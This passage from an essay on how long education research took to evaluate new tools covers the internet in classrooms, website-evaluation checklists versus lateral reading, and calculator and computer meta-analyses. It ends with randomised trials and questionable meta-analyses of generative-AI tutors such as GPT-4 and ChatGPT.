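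Teacher training followed, but unevenly. In 2005, 83% of connected schools had offered teachers training in the previous year on using the internet in the curriculum, but in about a third of those schools, no more than a quarter of the teachers had attended. *Technology and Equity in Schooling* (Warschauer, Knobel and Stone, 2004) compared richer and poorer California high schools that had similar numbers of students per computer. It found that teachers in the poorer schools had less reliable support, could not assume that students had a computer at home, and were under pressure to raise test scores.

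According to a survey of 3,159 teachers described in Education Week (2015), students most often used technology to practise basic skills (69% of teachers said their students did this sometimes or often), to research on the internet (66%) and to write (61%). Only 25% of teachers reported experiments, and 9% reported contributions to a blog or wiki. Cuban said teachers had "domesticated" the technology by fitting it into what they already did. A representative of the International Society for Technology in Education, which promotes classroom technology, thought that student-centred uses were still spreading and would take time.

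Cuban eventually found teachers who had changed. He observed 41 Silicon Valley classrooms for a book published in 2018, and in *Being Skeptical of Technology* he describes teachers who had mastered the technology so well that it stayed in the background of the lesson. Inside Higher Ed noted in an interview with him that he had sought out schools where many teachers used technology, so we can't tell from the book how common such teachers were. He stressed that they needed strong support and that others should not expect rapid change. The practice lag for the internet therefore has no clear end date. It was still continuing for many teachers ten years after 1994, and had ended for some after about twenty years.

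### The checklist for judging websites

Online research was one of students' most common activities, so they needed to know which websites to trust. For about two decades, schools and colleges taught this with checklists that didn't work. Mike Caulfield, who develops teaching materials on checking online claims, traced the history in *A Short History of CRAAP* (Hapgood, 2018). Caulfield promotes a rival method, but his dates come from published documents.

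The criteria came from libraries. In December 1978 a group of health professionals met to discuss how to choose printed health material, and considered qualities such as accuracy, currency and point of view. These are sensible things for a librarian with a limited budget to consider. When the web arrived, librarians applied much the same list to websites. In the earliest lesson plan Caulfield knows of, from 1996, Marsha Tate and Jan Alexander told students to consider accuracy, authority, objectivity, currency and coverage.

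Ann Scholz-Crane tested the approach two years later and got poor results. She asked students to evaluate two flawed websites, giving the checklist to only some of them but letting all of them use the whole web. One site carried a press release in which an organisation described its own research. Only 7 of 25 students recognised the organisation as an author, and others named the contact person at the bottom of the page. She found no sign that any student had left the original document to find out who was behind it, whereas all four librarians she tested did so. The students without the checklist were already asking much the same questions as those who had it, so it added little.

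Checklists spread anyway. In 2004 Sarah Blakeslee, a librarian at California State University, Chico, was preparing a workshop and could not remember the standard five terms. *The CRAAP Test* (Blakeslee, 2004) made them easier to remember as currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose, with 27 questions beneath them. Chico State's own account, *CRAAP Test Separates Good Resources from Bad*, describes the test as widely used in American schools and as far away as Australia.

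Caulfield's example of the test failing is an online "fact-check" that attacked a journalist's story about Russian reporters losing their jobs. The page was recent and well written, it cited its sources, and its stated purpose was to check facts. A student could spend twenty minutes on the test's questions without discovering that the publisher was RT, the Russian state broadcaster.

### How fact-checkers read

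In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) asked 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students to evaluate live websites while thinking aloud. In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. One was the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, with 64,000 members. The other was the American College of Pediatricians, a group of a few hundred that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples.

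The researchers scored each participant's conclusions about a site from 0 to 2. For the College's site, the fact-checkers all scored 2, the historians averaged 0.7 and the students 0.16. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable, but most students chose the College, whose site had a professional logo, a .org address and an article with scholarly references.

The fact-checkers did better because they left the site almost at once. One spent eight seconds on the College's page, then searched for the organisation's name and opened its Wikipedia entry, which led him to newspaper reports about the group. He went back to read the article only after that. Wineburg and McGrew called this lateral reading, because the reader opens new browser tabs alongside the first instead of scrolling down a single page. Lateral reading can also take longer. In another task, the students found the name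 of a lawsuit's financial backer sooner than the fact-checkers did, but more often relied on partisan sites and did not check the answer elsewhere.

The study was small, and Wineburg and McGrew chose the websites and wrote the scoring rules. It also didn't test a checklist, so it can't show directly that checklists did harm. It does show that highly educated people went wrong by trusting the features that students inspect when they follow a checklist. Joel Breakstone, one of Wineburg's colleagues, went further on Reich's podcast, TeachLab, and said that students often make mistakes because they use the strategies they were taught. The 1998 study suggests a milder conclusion, since students without a checklist relied on the same features. There is good evidence that the teaching wasted time, but thinner evidence that it made students worse at judging websites.

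Checklists may also have become less useful over time. Ziv and Bene point out in *Preparing College Students for a Digital Age* that spelling mistakes and amateurish graphics were useful warnings on the early web, before polished sites became cheap to produce. But the checklist was already failing in 1998.

### Testing a better method

The first classroom trial was *Improving university students' web savvy* (2019), a pilot with 67 students at a university on the American west coast, 29 of whom were in the classes that received the new lessons. In *Learning to evaluate*, McGrew (2020) then tried eight lessons based on fact-checkers' methods. According to Maryland Today, the 11th-graders who took them (aged 16 or 17) became better at investigating a site's source and finding reliable alternatives. For a larger trial, *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues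 (2021) trained high school teachers in one urban district, who taught six one-hour lessons over three months in a compulsory government course. Their students improved significantly more than students in the comparison classes.

Wineburg wrote in Education Week (2023) that students his team studied in Lincoln, Nebraska, nearly doubled their ability to make wise choices compared with their peers. He also cited a Canadian study in which students used fact-checking techniques six times as often after seven hours of teaching, and similar results from Sweden, Germany and Italy. Ratios like these can make a gain look larger than it is. If 5% of students checked a source before the lessons, a sixfold increase would still leave 70% who did not. But the results come from several countries and research teams, which is much better support than checklists ever had.

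| Step | Year | Years since the first web lesson plan |
|---|---|---|
| Librarians publish a lesson plan applying library criteria to websites | 1996 | 0 |
| A study finds that students do no better with the criteria | 1998 | 2 |
| Blakeslee names the CRAAP test | 2004 | 8 |
| Wineburg and McGrew describe lateral reading | 2017 | 21 |
| Researchers publish a classroom trial of the new method | 2019 | 23 |
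| Researchers test it across a school district | 2021 | 25 |

The evidence lag was therefore about 23 years, or 25 if a pilot with 67 students is too small to count as evidence. Justin Reich began teaching high school history students to search the web in 2003. He gave them checklists and advised them to avoid Wikipedia and prefer .org addresses to .com ones. He writes that teachers spent nearly two decades on methods that did not work.

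The research itself did not need that long. Wineburg and McGrew's sessions took about 45 minutes each, and the district trial fitted into three months. For most of the delay, few people tested what they were teaching, despite a warning in 1998. Most librarians Caulfield spoke to had realised years earlier that checklists failed, but did not know what else to do.

Better evidence did not end the teaching of checklists either. Between May 2019 and April 2020, Ziv and Bene reviewed the advice that 50 leading American universities gave students on judging online sources, and found checklist methods at 48 of them. A few librarians had started changing their teaching sooner. *Rethinking CRAAP* describes how staff at Northern Essex Community College in Massachusetts began replacing the test with lateral reading in some sessions in autumn 2018, before any classroom trial had appeared.

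### What Reich concludes about AI

Reich argues in *What Past Education Tech Failures Can Teach Us* (2025) that schools are about to repeat the mistake. Organisations already publish frameworks for "AI literacy", and consultants train teachers to use chatbots. In his view, the frameworks and training have about as much evidence behind them as the CRAAP test had when it was invented. He expects good evidence to take a decade or more, and thinks people will know a lot by 2035.

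Reich wants schools to call whatever they try with AI an experiment, and to compare students' work from before and after. He does not tell them to wait, because pupils are already using AI. A science teacher who lets students get feedback from a chatbot could compare the new lab reports with reports from 2022. Schools that admit at the start that they are experimenting can also change course more easily. Reich told Boryga that schools would have found it easier to ban smartphones later if they had admitted at first that they were only trying them out.

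According to the essay, Reich has also never come across a school system that adopted a new digital technology quickly and saw lasting benefits for its students. A specialist's observation is some evidence, but weaker than a comparison of fast and slow adopters. Web literacy is only one case, so it doesn't show that every new kind of teaching takes decades to test. It attracted little research for years, whereas the Stanford review found 52 strong studies of AI in education only four years after ChatGPT's launch. But most of those studies test whether AI tools help people learn, not how to teach students to judge what a chatbot tells them, which is the closer parallel to web literacy.

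Reich says that nobody yet knows how to teach AI, but he has also published a 56-page guide to AI for schools, based on interviews with more than 90 teachers, administrators and students. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, criticizes much of its content as "folk knowledge". Reich would probably agree with that description, since he presents the guide as provisional, but a busy school may treat it as settled advice.

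State legislators have passed laws on media literacy and AI literacy without waiting for the evidence. By 2017 Connecticut, Washington, Rhode Island and Utah had passed laws on teaching media literacy or digital citizenship, two years before the first trial of lateral reading lessons. According to Dukes, Reich and Jackson (2026), in *AI Literacy Part 1 "Where Angels Fear to Tread" with Sam Wineburg*, California became the first state to require AI literacy teaching in autumn 2024, and several others have followed.

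## What research found about calculators and computers, and when

Researchers began testing calculators in classrooms almost as soon as pupils could buy them, so evidence started to build up much sooner than it did for web literacy. According to Ellington, there were more than 120 studies of how calculators affect students by 2000. A typical study compared the test scores of classes that used calculators in maths lessons with those of classes that didn't. The tests and the pupils' ages varied, so reviewers needed a common scale to combine the results.

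### Effect sizes and meta-analysis

The usual scale is the effect size:

effect size = (average score of the calculator group − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. On most tests, about two-thirds of pupils score within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose a calculator class averages 66 marks, a comparison class averages 62, and the standard deviation is 16. The effect size is (66 − 62) ÷ 16 = 0.25, which means that an average pupil in the calculator class would outscore about 60% of the comparison class. A negative effect size means that the calculator group did worse. If the standard deviation were only 8, the same four-mark difference would give an effect size of 0.5.

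A meta-analysis is a statistical combination of many studies' effect sizes. It gives large studies more weight because chance affects their results less. Ellington, like most people who do meta-analyses, weighted each study by 1 ÷ variance, where the variance measures how far chance could have moved the result. For an effect size g and groups of n₁ and n₂ pupils:

variance = (n₁ + n₂) ÷ (n₁ × n₂) + g² ÷ (2 × (n₁ + n₂))

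Suppose one study has 200 pupils in each group and an effect size of 0.05, while another has 20 in each group and an effect size of 0.65. Their variances are about 0.010 and 0.105, so their weights are about 100 and 9.5. The simple average is 0.35, but the weighted average is 0.10. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data, runs from −0.09 to 0.29. It includes zero, so these two studies could not rule out that calculators made no difference.

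Averages are hard to interpret when studies disagree by more than chance would explain. When they did, Ellington removed extreme results and, if the remaining studies still disagreed, split them by pupils' age or ability. Splitting the studies can reveal real differences between groups of pupils, but removing extreme results makes the evidence look more consistent than it was.

Publication bias can also distort a meta-analysis. Researchers are more likely to write up a study that found a difference, and journals are more likely to print it, so the published studies may exaggerate the effect. Calculator research has some protection from this because students wrote so much of it for their degrees, and university libraries keep dissertations whatever their results. Of the 53 studies in Ellington's meta-analysis, 37 were doctoral dissertations or master's theses and eight were journal articles.

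Ellington also calculated how many missing studies with an effect of zero would make each result statistically insignificant. For example, if ten studies average an effect of 0.20 and the result stops being significant below 0.15, four would be enough. Several of Ellington's results were about that fragile. Fewer studies would be needed if the missing ones had found harm, so the calculation is optimistic.

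### The early reviews

The mathematics educator Marilyn Suydam published her first review in 1976, when about a quarter of American classrooms had calculators. She found 24 studies, most of them small, short and badly designed, and could conclude little except that children generally enjoyed using calculators.

In *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, Roberts (1980) reviewed 34 studies, from elementary school to college. Students who used calculators tended to get better at computation, especially if they could also use them on the test. Roberts found very little evidence that they understood mathematical concepts better.

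Other reviewers in the same period read many of the same studies but gave different advice. In 1981 Rabe counted 14 studies in which the calculator group did significantly better and two in which it did worse. A year later Neubauer, working from five studies and some evaluations of standardised test scores, concluded that calculators did not help weaker pupils and that elementary schools should not use them at all.

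Part of the trouble was that several reviewers only counted the studies on each side, which can hide a real effect. Barton's *What Does the Research Say about Achievement of Students Who Use Calculator Technologies* gives the count from Suydam's reviews, which had grown to 75 studies with over 95 comparisons. The calculator group did better in 43 comparisons and worse in five, and 47 showed no significant difference. Many of the 47 may have missed a real gain, because a study with 20 pupils in each group would detect a true effect of 0.2 only about one time in ten. If calculators had no effect, there should have been about as many significant losses as gains.

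Ray Hembree's 1984 dissertation, the first large meta-analysis of calculator studies, combined 79 studies from 1969 to 1982. He and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published the results in a journal in 1986. They found that average pupils who used calculators in lessons improved at paper-and-pencil arithmetic and at solving problems. The exception was Grade 4 (ages nine and ten), where pupils who had used calculators did worse at arithmetic without them, with an effect size of −0.15 across seven studies. Hembree and Dessart still judged calculators generally beneficial, but warned that they might not suit every age and topic.

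### Tests with and without the calculator

Hembree separated the studies that let pupils use calculators in the final test from those that did not, and Ellington did the same for studies from 1983 to 2000. Ellington's dissertation covered 53 studies, and a 2003 journal article covered 54. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, a review by Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018) for an English education charity, gives the effect sizes from both meta-analyses.

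| Skill tested | Calculators not allowed in the test | Calculators allowed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Calculation (Ellington, 2003) | −0.02 | 0.41 |
| Understanding of concepts (Ellington, 2003) | −0.05 | 0.44 |
| Basic skills overall (Ellington, 2003) | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The overall figure without calculators is higher than the two figures above it, probably because it includes studies that tested a mixture of skills.

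The two columns separate what pupils can do with a calculator from what they can do alone. A pupil with a calculator can work out that 347 × 28 is 9,716 without knowing how to multiply, so a high score on a test that allows calculators doesn't show that the pupil has learned multiplication. Someone could truthfully say that calculators raise calculation scores by 0.41 or that they add nothing, depending on whether the test allows them. Results from tests with calculators may be more useful for adults who always have one to hand, but a teacher who wants to know whether pupils are ready for algebra needs results from tests without them.

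In Ellington's dissertation, problem solving improved a little whether or not the test allowed calculators. The effect size was 0.12 on tests that did not allow them and, for pupils in grades 6 to 12, 0.20 on tests that did. Pupils who had used calculators also had slightly better attitudes to maths.

Weaker pupils seem to have gained the most. Their effect size for calculation was 0.51 when they could use calculators in the test and 0.30 when they could not. The gain without calculators is more surprising because Hembree had found none for this group. It would take ten missing studies to make that gain statistically insignificant.

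Students who had used graphing calculators in lessons were worse at calculating without them (effect size −0.27), although two missing studies would be enough to make this result statistically insignificant. Texas Instruments' *Learning Gains from Teaching with Graphing Calculators* cites a meta-analysis of 54 studies as evidence that these devices raise achievement. The number matches Ellington's 2003 article, in which only 22 of the studies were about graphing calculators.

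### Two official verdicts

In 2006 the US president set up the National Mathematics Advisory Panel to recommend improvements in maths teaching based on the best scientific evidence. In its 2008 report, *Foundations for Success*, the panel accepted only 11 calculator studies as rigorous enough, and only one was less than 20 years old. It found that using calculators for up to a year had little or no effect on calculation, problem solving or understanding of concepts. It could not judge the effects of children using calculators for many years from an early age, because nobody had studied this adequately.

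The panel also surveyed algebra teachers, who worried about pupils' use of calculators in earlier grades. It warned that pupils would become less fluent if calculators kept them from learning to compute automatically, but it had no evidence on whether calculators do that. Texas Instruments was one of the panel's five named donors, but nothing in the panel's cautious verdict suggests that the donation influenced it.

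In England, Hodgen and colleagues rated the evidence on calculators as strong and concluded that they do not generally harm arithmetic, and can improve it when teachers build them into lessons alongside mental methods. They advised that primary pupils should not use calculators every day and that secondary pupils should have freer access. The Education Endowment Foundation commissioned the review. The government has designated the foundation and another charity together as the official centre for evidence on what works in education, so the review is about as close as England has come to official agreement on the question.

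The American and English reviewers disagreed about whether calculators help, largely because they accepted different studies. Hodgen and colleagues relied on the two large meta-analyses, which together covered 133 studies, including many that would not have met the American panel's standards. Neither group found that calculators generally do harm over a few months or a year, although Hodgen and colleagues noted the poor result in grade 4.

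Four years after the government removed calculators from England's maths tests for 11-year-olds, the Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* discussed whether that decision was right, but did not quite answer the question. It compared calculators to dictionaries, which pupils don't take into spelling tests but should still learn to use.

### Computers and the internet

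Computers have a longer research record than calculators, and their measured effects have shrunk as the research has improved. Hodgen and colleagues collected 11 meta-analyses of technology in maths teaching. Several covered computer-assisted instruction, in which a program teaches part of the course or sets and marks exercises. The average effect size was 0.41 in Hartley's 1977 meta-analysis, which they gave their lowest quality rating, and 0.28 in Kuchler's 1998 one. In 2013, Cheung and Slavin analysed 74 studies of programs used in realistic conditions for at least 12 weeks and found an average of 0.16. When they kept only the large randomised trials, the average fell to 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero.

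Intelligent tutoring systems, which adapt to each pupil's answers, did no better. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper (2013) compared them with ordinary teaching and found an average effect of 0.01. The programs and the pupils changed over these decades, so better research methods may not explain the whole decline. But programs should have improved as computers did, which would have raised the results.

The largest effects came from small experiments. Nine studies of dynamic geometry software, which lets pupils drag the corners of a shape and watch its properties change, had an average effect size of 1.02. Most were small and short, and Hodgen and colleagues thought the figure was probably inflated. Chauhan's 2017 meta-analysis of technology in primary schools found an effect size of 0.47 for maths, but more than half of its studies had not tested pupils beforehand, so nobody can tell whether the computer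 groups in those studies were already ahead.

Changing how teachers teach seems to help more than adding a computer program. In a 2008 review of primary maths, Slavin and Lake found a median effect size of 0.33 for programmes that trained teachers in different ways of running lessons, 0.19 for computer programs, and 0.10 for new textbooks and curricula.

The economists Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan circulated the best-known study of internet access in 2002 and published it in 2006. They examined the E-rate, the federal discount on school internet connections, in California. Poorer schools got larger discounts, so the economists could estimate how strongly schools responded to the price. By the end of the study period, California had about two-thirds more connected classrooms than it would have had without the discount. This is firmer evidence than the national surveys that the E-rate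 sped up wiring.

Goolsbee and Guryan found no clear effect on test scores. They had only a few years of data, from a time when most teachers did not feel prepared to use the internet in lessons, so their result doesn't show what teachers might eventually do with it. Tests of basic subjects may also miss gains such as practice in finding information. Still, their result is hard to reconcile with the hope that access alone would raise achievement.

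### Short trials and ordinary classrooms

Critics can object that trials last only a few weeks and have an interested teacher and a researcher on hand, unlike ordinary classrooms. For computers, this objection is largely correct. The average effect shrank in large trials, and the American panel cited a big national study in which teaching software had no significant effect under typical conditions. Li and Ma (2010), whose meta-analysis Hodgen and colleagues include, found smaller gains in studies lasting more than a year than in those lasting a term.

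Good results in one country may also not be repeated in another. In England, Slavin and colleagues tried an American approach that combined technology with group work. Teachers there already sat pupils in groups by ability, which got in the way of the mixed-ability groups the method needed.

The calculator studies were longer than the objection suggests. In Ellington's collection, nearly 60% lasted more than 30 days, and the longest ran for about three and a half school years. But seven studies only gave pupils a test and involved no teaching with calculators, and just three checked what pupils remembered later, after gaps of two to twelve weeks. The trials therefore provide very little evidence on lasting effects, including the effects of relying on calculators for years, which is what critics worry about most.

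The trials may also have missed effects because the comparison pupils had calculators too. Most American eighth-graders were using one for maths at home by 1990, so keeping calculators out of a class did not stop its pupils from using them. This would shrink any difference between the groups, whether calculators helped or harmed. The problem gets worse as a tool spreads, which is a reason to run trials early.

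Surveys of ordinary schools can fill some of the gap, although they are weaker than trials at showing cause and effect. Using international test data from 2007, Hodgen found that pupils aged nine or ten scored lower in countries that allowed free use of calculators than in countries that restricted or banned them. Among pupils aged 13 or 14, the pattern was reversed. Countries differ in many other ways, but the result for younger pupils is consistent with Hembree's warning about grade 4. The studies Ellington reviewed don't resolve the question, because nearly 70% involved grades 8 to 12 and very few involved children in the first years of school.

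A five-year study of English primary pupils also suggests that the amount of use matters. Children whose teachers gave them calculators on most days, or only rarely, had lower attainment than those in between. Teachers may hand calculators more often to pupils who are already struggling, which would produce part of this pattern even if calculators did no harm.

The best long-term evidence comes from the Calculator Aware Number project, which gave children calculators from the age of six. Kenneth Ruthven compared pupils who had spent their whole primary schooling in project schools with pupils from other schools. The project pupils understood arithmetic better and were more fluent in it. They also used calculators less, because their teachers had taught them for years to break numbers apart in their heads. The other schools had drilled pupils in quick-fire sums, which taught them to answer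 fast or give up. Ruthven's results show that early calculator use can go with good arithmetic, but because the teaching was so different, they don't show that calculators caused it.

Studies of graphing technology had similar results. Barton reviewed 52 of them, from beginning algebra to calculus. Of the 46 that reported overall achievement, 29 found that students with the technology did better, one found that students without it did better, and 13 found no difference. But most of the researchers who tried to isolate the effect of the technology, by giving both groups the same textbook, homework, exams and kind of teaching, found no significant difference. Much of the gain in the other studies may have come from lessons that teachers had redesigned around the calculator. Similarly, in Ellington's dissertation, seven results from courses with specially written calculator materials averaged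 0.71 for problem solving, compared with 0.20 or less in ordinary courses, although seven results were too few for a proper statistical test.

These results make the objection less damaging to the case for calculators, since it is no surprise that good lessons produced the gains. They also mean that schools could not expect the same gains just by allowing calculators.

### How long the evidence took

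Pocket calculators first went on sale in 1970 and became cheap in 1976, so the table counts from both dates.

| Step | Year | Years since 1970 | Years since 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suydam reviews 24 mostly weak studies | 1976 | 6 | 0 |
| Roberts reviews 34 studies | 1980 | 10 | 4 |
| Hembree completes the first large meta-analysis | 1984 | 14 | 8 |
| Hembree and Dessart publish it in a journal | 1986 | 16 | 10 |
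| Ellington updates it with 53 newer studies | 2000 | 30 | 24 |
| The American panel finds little or no effect | 2008 | 38 | 32 |
| Hodgen and colleagues find that calculators can help | 2018 | 48 | 42 |

Researchers therefore took about eight to ten years after calculators became cheap to find out whether a few months of use in lessons damages arithmetic. Hembree's answer has held up well since. Researchers still had not established the effects of many years of use from early childhood when the American panel reviewed the evidence in 2008, more than thirty years after the $8 calculator.

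Most of the wait for official agreement had little to do with how long research takes. Ten of the 11 studies that the American panel accepted were at least 20 years old, so a similar panel could have reached much the same verdict in the late 1980s, but few people in authority had asked for one. Professional bodies and exam boards did not wait for the evidence. The NCTM, for example, endorsed calculators two years before Suydam's first review.

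For the internet, the lag was eight years from 1994, when a third of American schools were online, to the first version of Goolsbee and Guryan's study, and twelve years to its publication. They studied only the effects of access. Computer-assisted instruction has no comparable date, because programs kept changing and each generation needed new trials. Hodgen and colleagues noted in 2018 that some of the systems in the strongest studies were already obsolete. Basic calculators changed so little that Hembree's results from the 1970s were still worth citing forty years later.

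## What is known about learning with generative AI

Researchers tested AI chatbots in classrooms much sooner after their release than they had tested calculators. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by autumn 2023 a team led from the University of Pennsylvania was running a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The trial, reported by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, compared three ways of practising maths, two of which used a chatbot.

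### A chatbot with and without safeguards

About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each session the teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. The groups differed only in the resources they had during practice. One group of classes had textbooks and notes. A second group also had a chat window running GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which behaved much like ChatGPT. The third group had the same window with two safeguards. The researchers gave GPT-4 the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers, and told it to offer hints but never the full answer.

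One problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The plain chatbot would usually just work out the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. The version with safeguards would first ask what the student had tried. If the student thought the slope was 2, it had instructions to point out that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope.

| Practice help | Average practice mark (out of 100) | Average exam mark, without help |
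|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice marks by 48% but lowered exam marks by 17%, or 5.4 marks out of 100 (an effect size of about −0.2). Students whose chatbot had safeguards did far better in practice than students with textbooks, but no better or worse in the exam. Ellington's meta-analysis found almost no such loss among pupils who had used calculators in lessons, perhaps because a calculator solves only part of the problem.

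When the researchers asked GPT-4 for the answer to each of these problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes do not seem to have misled students, who did no worse on exam questions that matched the problems where its reasoning had gone wrong. Most students asked only for the answer and seem to have copied it without following the steps. They had a reason to copy, since practice marks counted towards their grades.

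The researchers added both safeguards at once, so the trial can't show which one helped. Students also took the exam straight after practising, so the trial doesn't show what they remembered months later. The students were poor judges of the effect. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the safeguards thought they had done better in the exam when they had not. Schools therefore have reason to be wary of relying on impressions. In the survey by Campos and Singleton, a quarter of principals believed that AI had already improved learning at their schools.

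### Later trials

Some later trials found gains. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo et al., 2025) reports a trial with four high school classes in which GPT-4 sessions replaced some students' ordinary English homework. Those students learned at least as much as the others, and one group of them learned more.

A trial in Sierra Leone, included in the Stanford review by Walker and colleagues, found a larger gain. Google, which was testing its own product, ran the trial with its partner Fab AI among 1,423 maths pupils in grades 7 and 8. For eight weeks, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning mode, which leads students through a problem, in half of their maths lessons. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, and pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. But the pupils with AI also worked in pairs towards goals set by the teacher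 and discussed the work as a class, while the comparison pupils had standard lessons. Some of the gain may have come from this new lesson format, as it probably did in many studies of graphing calculators.

The same review describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026), in which 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic with either AI or traditional resources. The AI group knew more both at the end and a week later. Students who had mainly used AI to draft their essays wrote better ones with it, but the advantage disappeared when they had to write alone. This last comparison is weaker than the rest of the trial because students chose how to use the AI, and keener students may have asked for more explanations.

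The largest school trial found almost no benefit from an AI tutor. In Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026), 6,997 American pupils in grades 6 to 8 practised maths on a computer program, with or without an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations. Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly, answered fewer questions, and had learned no more when tested later. When pupils had to get three questions right in a row before moving on, the tutor helped on one practised item but not on the broader test. Large trials of older teaching software had also been disappointing.

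Other trials found that students learned less with AI. Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) asked 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England to study two passages of text. Those who took notes understood and remembered more than those who only used a chatbot, although the pupils preferred the chatbot. Barcaui (2025) had 85 Brazilian business students prepare a presentation with or without ChatGPT, and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group did worse, but it had also spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 hours for the other group. The loss may have come mostly from studying less, though this is hard to separate from the effect of ChatGPT itself because people use it to save time.

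AI can also affect pupils through their teachers. Sungu and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 193 Turkish teachers and gave some of them a GPT-4o assistant for a semester. The teachers mostly used it to produce materials, which they barely revised. Their pupils became less motivated, although nobody had told them about the AI. Exam scores did not change on average, but they fell among pupils of the weaker teachers. By contrast, an American trial with 900 tutors gave some of them AI suggestions during live maths sessions, and more of their pupils mastered the lesson topics, especially the pupils of less experienced tutors. These tutors still had to do the teaching themselves, whereas finished materials can replace some of a teacher's own thinking.

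Unlike trials, in which researchers assign the tools, records of ordinary practice show what students do when they choose for themselves. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions with an American maths program, from grade 5 to college. They compared text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. In supervised tests, their odds of answering those problems correctly fell by about 25% compared with the graph problems. For students who would otherwise have answered 80% correctly, that is a fall to about 75%. Rismanchian told FutureEd that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science. The researchers could not see whether students had used a chatbot, but it is hard to think of another reason why results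 would worsen only on the easily copied problems.

### What the Stanford review could conclude

Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in the Stanford review are strong studies, but most of the others did not try to test cause and effect. Of the 868 papers in the latest round, 201 were randomised trials or used a carefully chosen comparison group, and 32 met the standard. Walker and colleagues may have missed some good studies, because they used an AI model for the first screening and searched mainly preprints, which journals have not yet reviewed.

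The review's main finding is that AI seems better for learning when students use it to explain new material or guide their practice than when it does the work for them. Neither explanations nor guided practice helped consistently, and several tutors and hint systems did no better than ordinary textbooks or practice programs. Only five of the 28 new studies of student tools took place in American schools, so the review offers limited guidance for schools in the United States.

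Trials also give conflicting results on whether a chatbot should hold back answers. Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5. Students who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation scored higher afterwards than those who first got encouragement and hints. In a German trial with 241 pupils in grades 7 to 9, ordinary ChatGPT worked as well as a version with added prompts about study strategies. The Turkish result is therefore a poor basis for a general rule that AI tutors must never give the answer. The Turkish students had graded practice and a chatbot that was often wrong, while Cao's volunteers took part online and had less reason to copy.

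### Large averages from weak studies

Meta-analyses report much more positive results. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) counts 39 meta-analyses of AI in education, all of which reported substantial benefits. Two of the most prominent were about ChatGPT. Deng and colleagues combined 62 studies and found an average effect size of 0.70, and Wang and Fan combined 51 and found 0.87. At 0.87, an average student with ChatGPT would outscore about 81% of students without it, which would make a general chatbot more effective than tutoring programs that developers had refined for decades.

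The studies behind these two averages often had small samples, as Ben Williamson, who studies education technology at the University of Edinburgh, notes in *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* (Code Acts in Education). With 35 students in each group, for example, chance can easily move an effect size by almost 0.5 in either direction. If the true effect is 0.1, some studies will find 0.5 and others −0.3, and the average will be far too high if only the first kind are published. Reviews of calculator research were partly protected from this because they could include unpublished dissertations, whereas Deng and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed articles and conference papers.

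The studies in Deng's review were also limited in duration, because they were published between December 2022 and August 2024 and researchers had at most 21 months to run, write up and publish them.

Some studies let students use ChatGPT during the test. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, compare this to an open-book exam, where higher marks don't show that students have learned more. Both meta-analyses measured "performance", which can include work done with ChatGPT's help. But Deng's title is about whether ChatGPT enhances learning, and Wang and Fan recommended its widespread use to support learning. Similarly, calculators raised calculation scores mainly when pupils could use them in the test.

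Lawson and colleagues re-examined the studies behind both meta-analyses and found that many were poorly controlled. The ChatGPT group often had different teaching, more practice or more time than the comparison group, or the published description gave too little detail to tell. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana, found similar faults when he audited 14 of the 39 meta-analyses. Barshay describes one study in which nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions at all. Another measured whether students felt less anxious after talking to a chatbot, rather than how much they learned. O'Neill also found references to papers about generative AI that supposedly predated its public release. Scholars had cited the 14 meta-analyses more than 3,000 times.

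Researchers may have had little encouragement to report failures. Two-thirds of the calls for papers that O'Neill examined specifically asked for research on the benefits of AI in education. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues combined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses and found severe publication bias. Results also varied so much between studies that an average across all of them means little. Beth Tipton, a specialist in meta-analysis at Northwestern University, compared averaging them to asking whether maths education works. Bartoš and colleagues still think it plausible that AI helps people learn, but say the evidence is too poor to base recommendations on.

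Wang and Fan's meta-analysis is the only one of the 39 that Barshay reports as retracted. The journal published it on 6 May 2025 and retracted it on 22 April 2026, after Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic, two scholars in Norway, pointed out discrepancies. By then, other papers had cited it hundreds of times. According to the *Retraction Note*, Wang and Fan did not respond to the journal's correspondence about the retraction.

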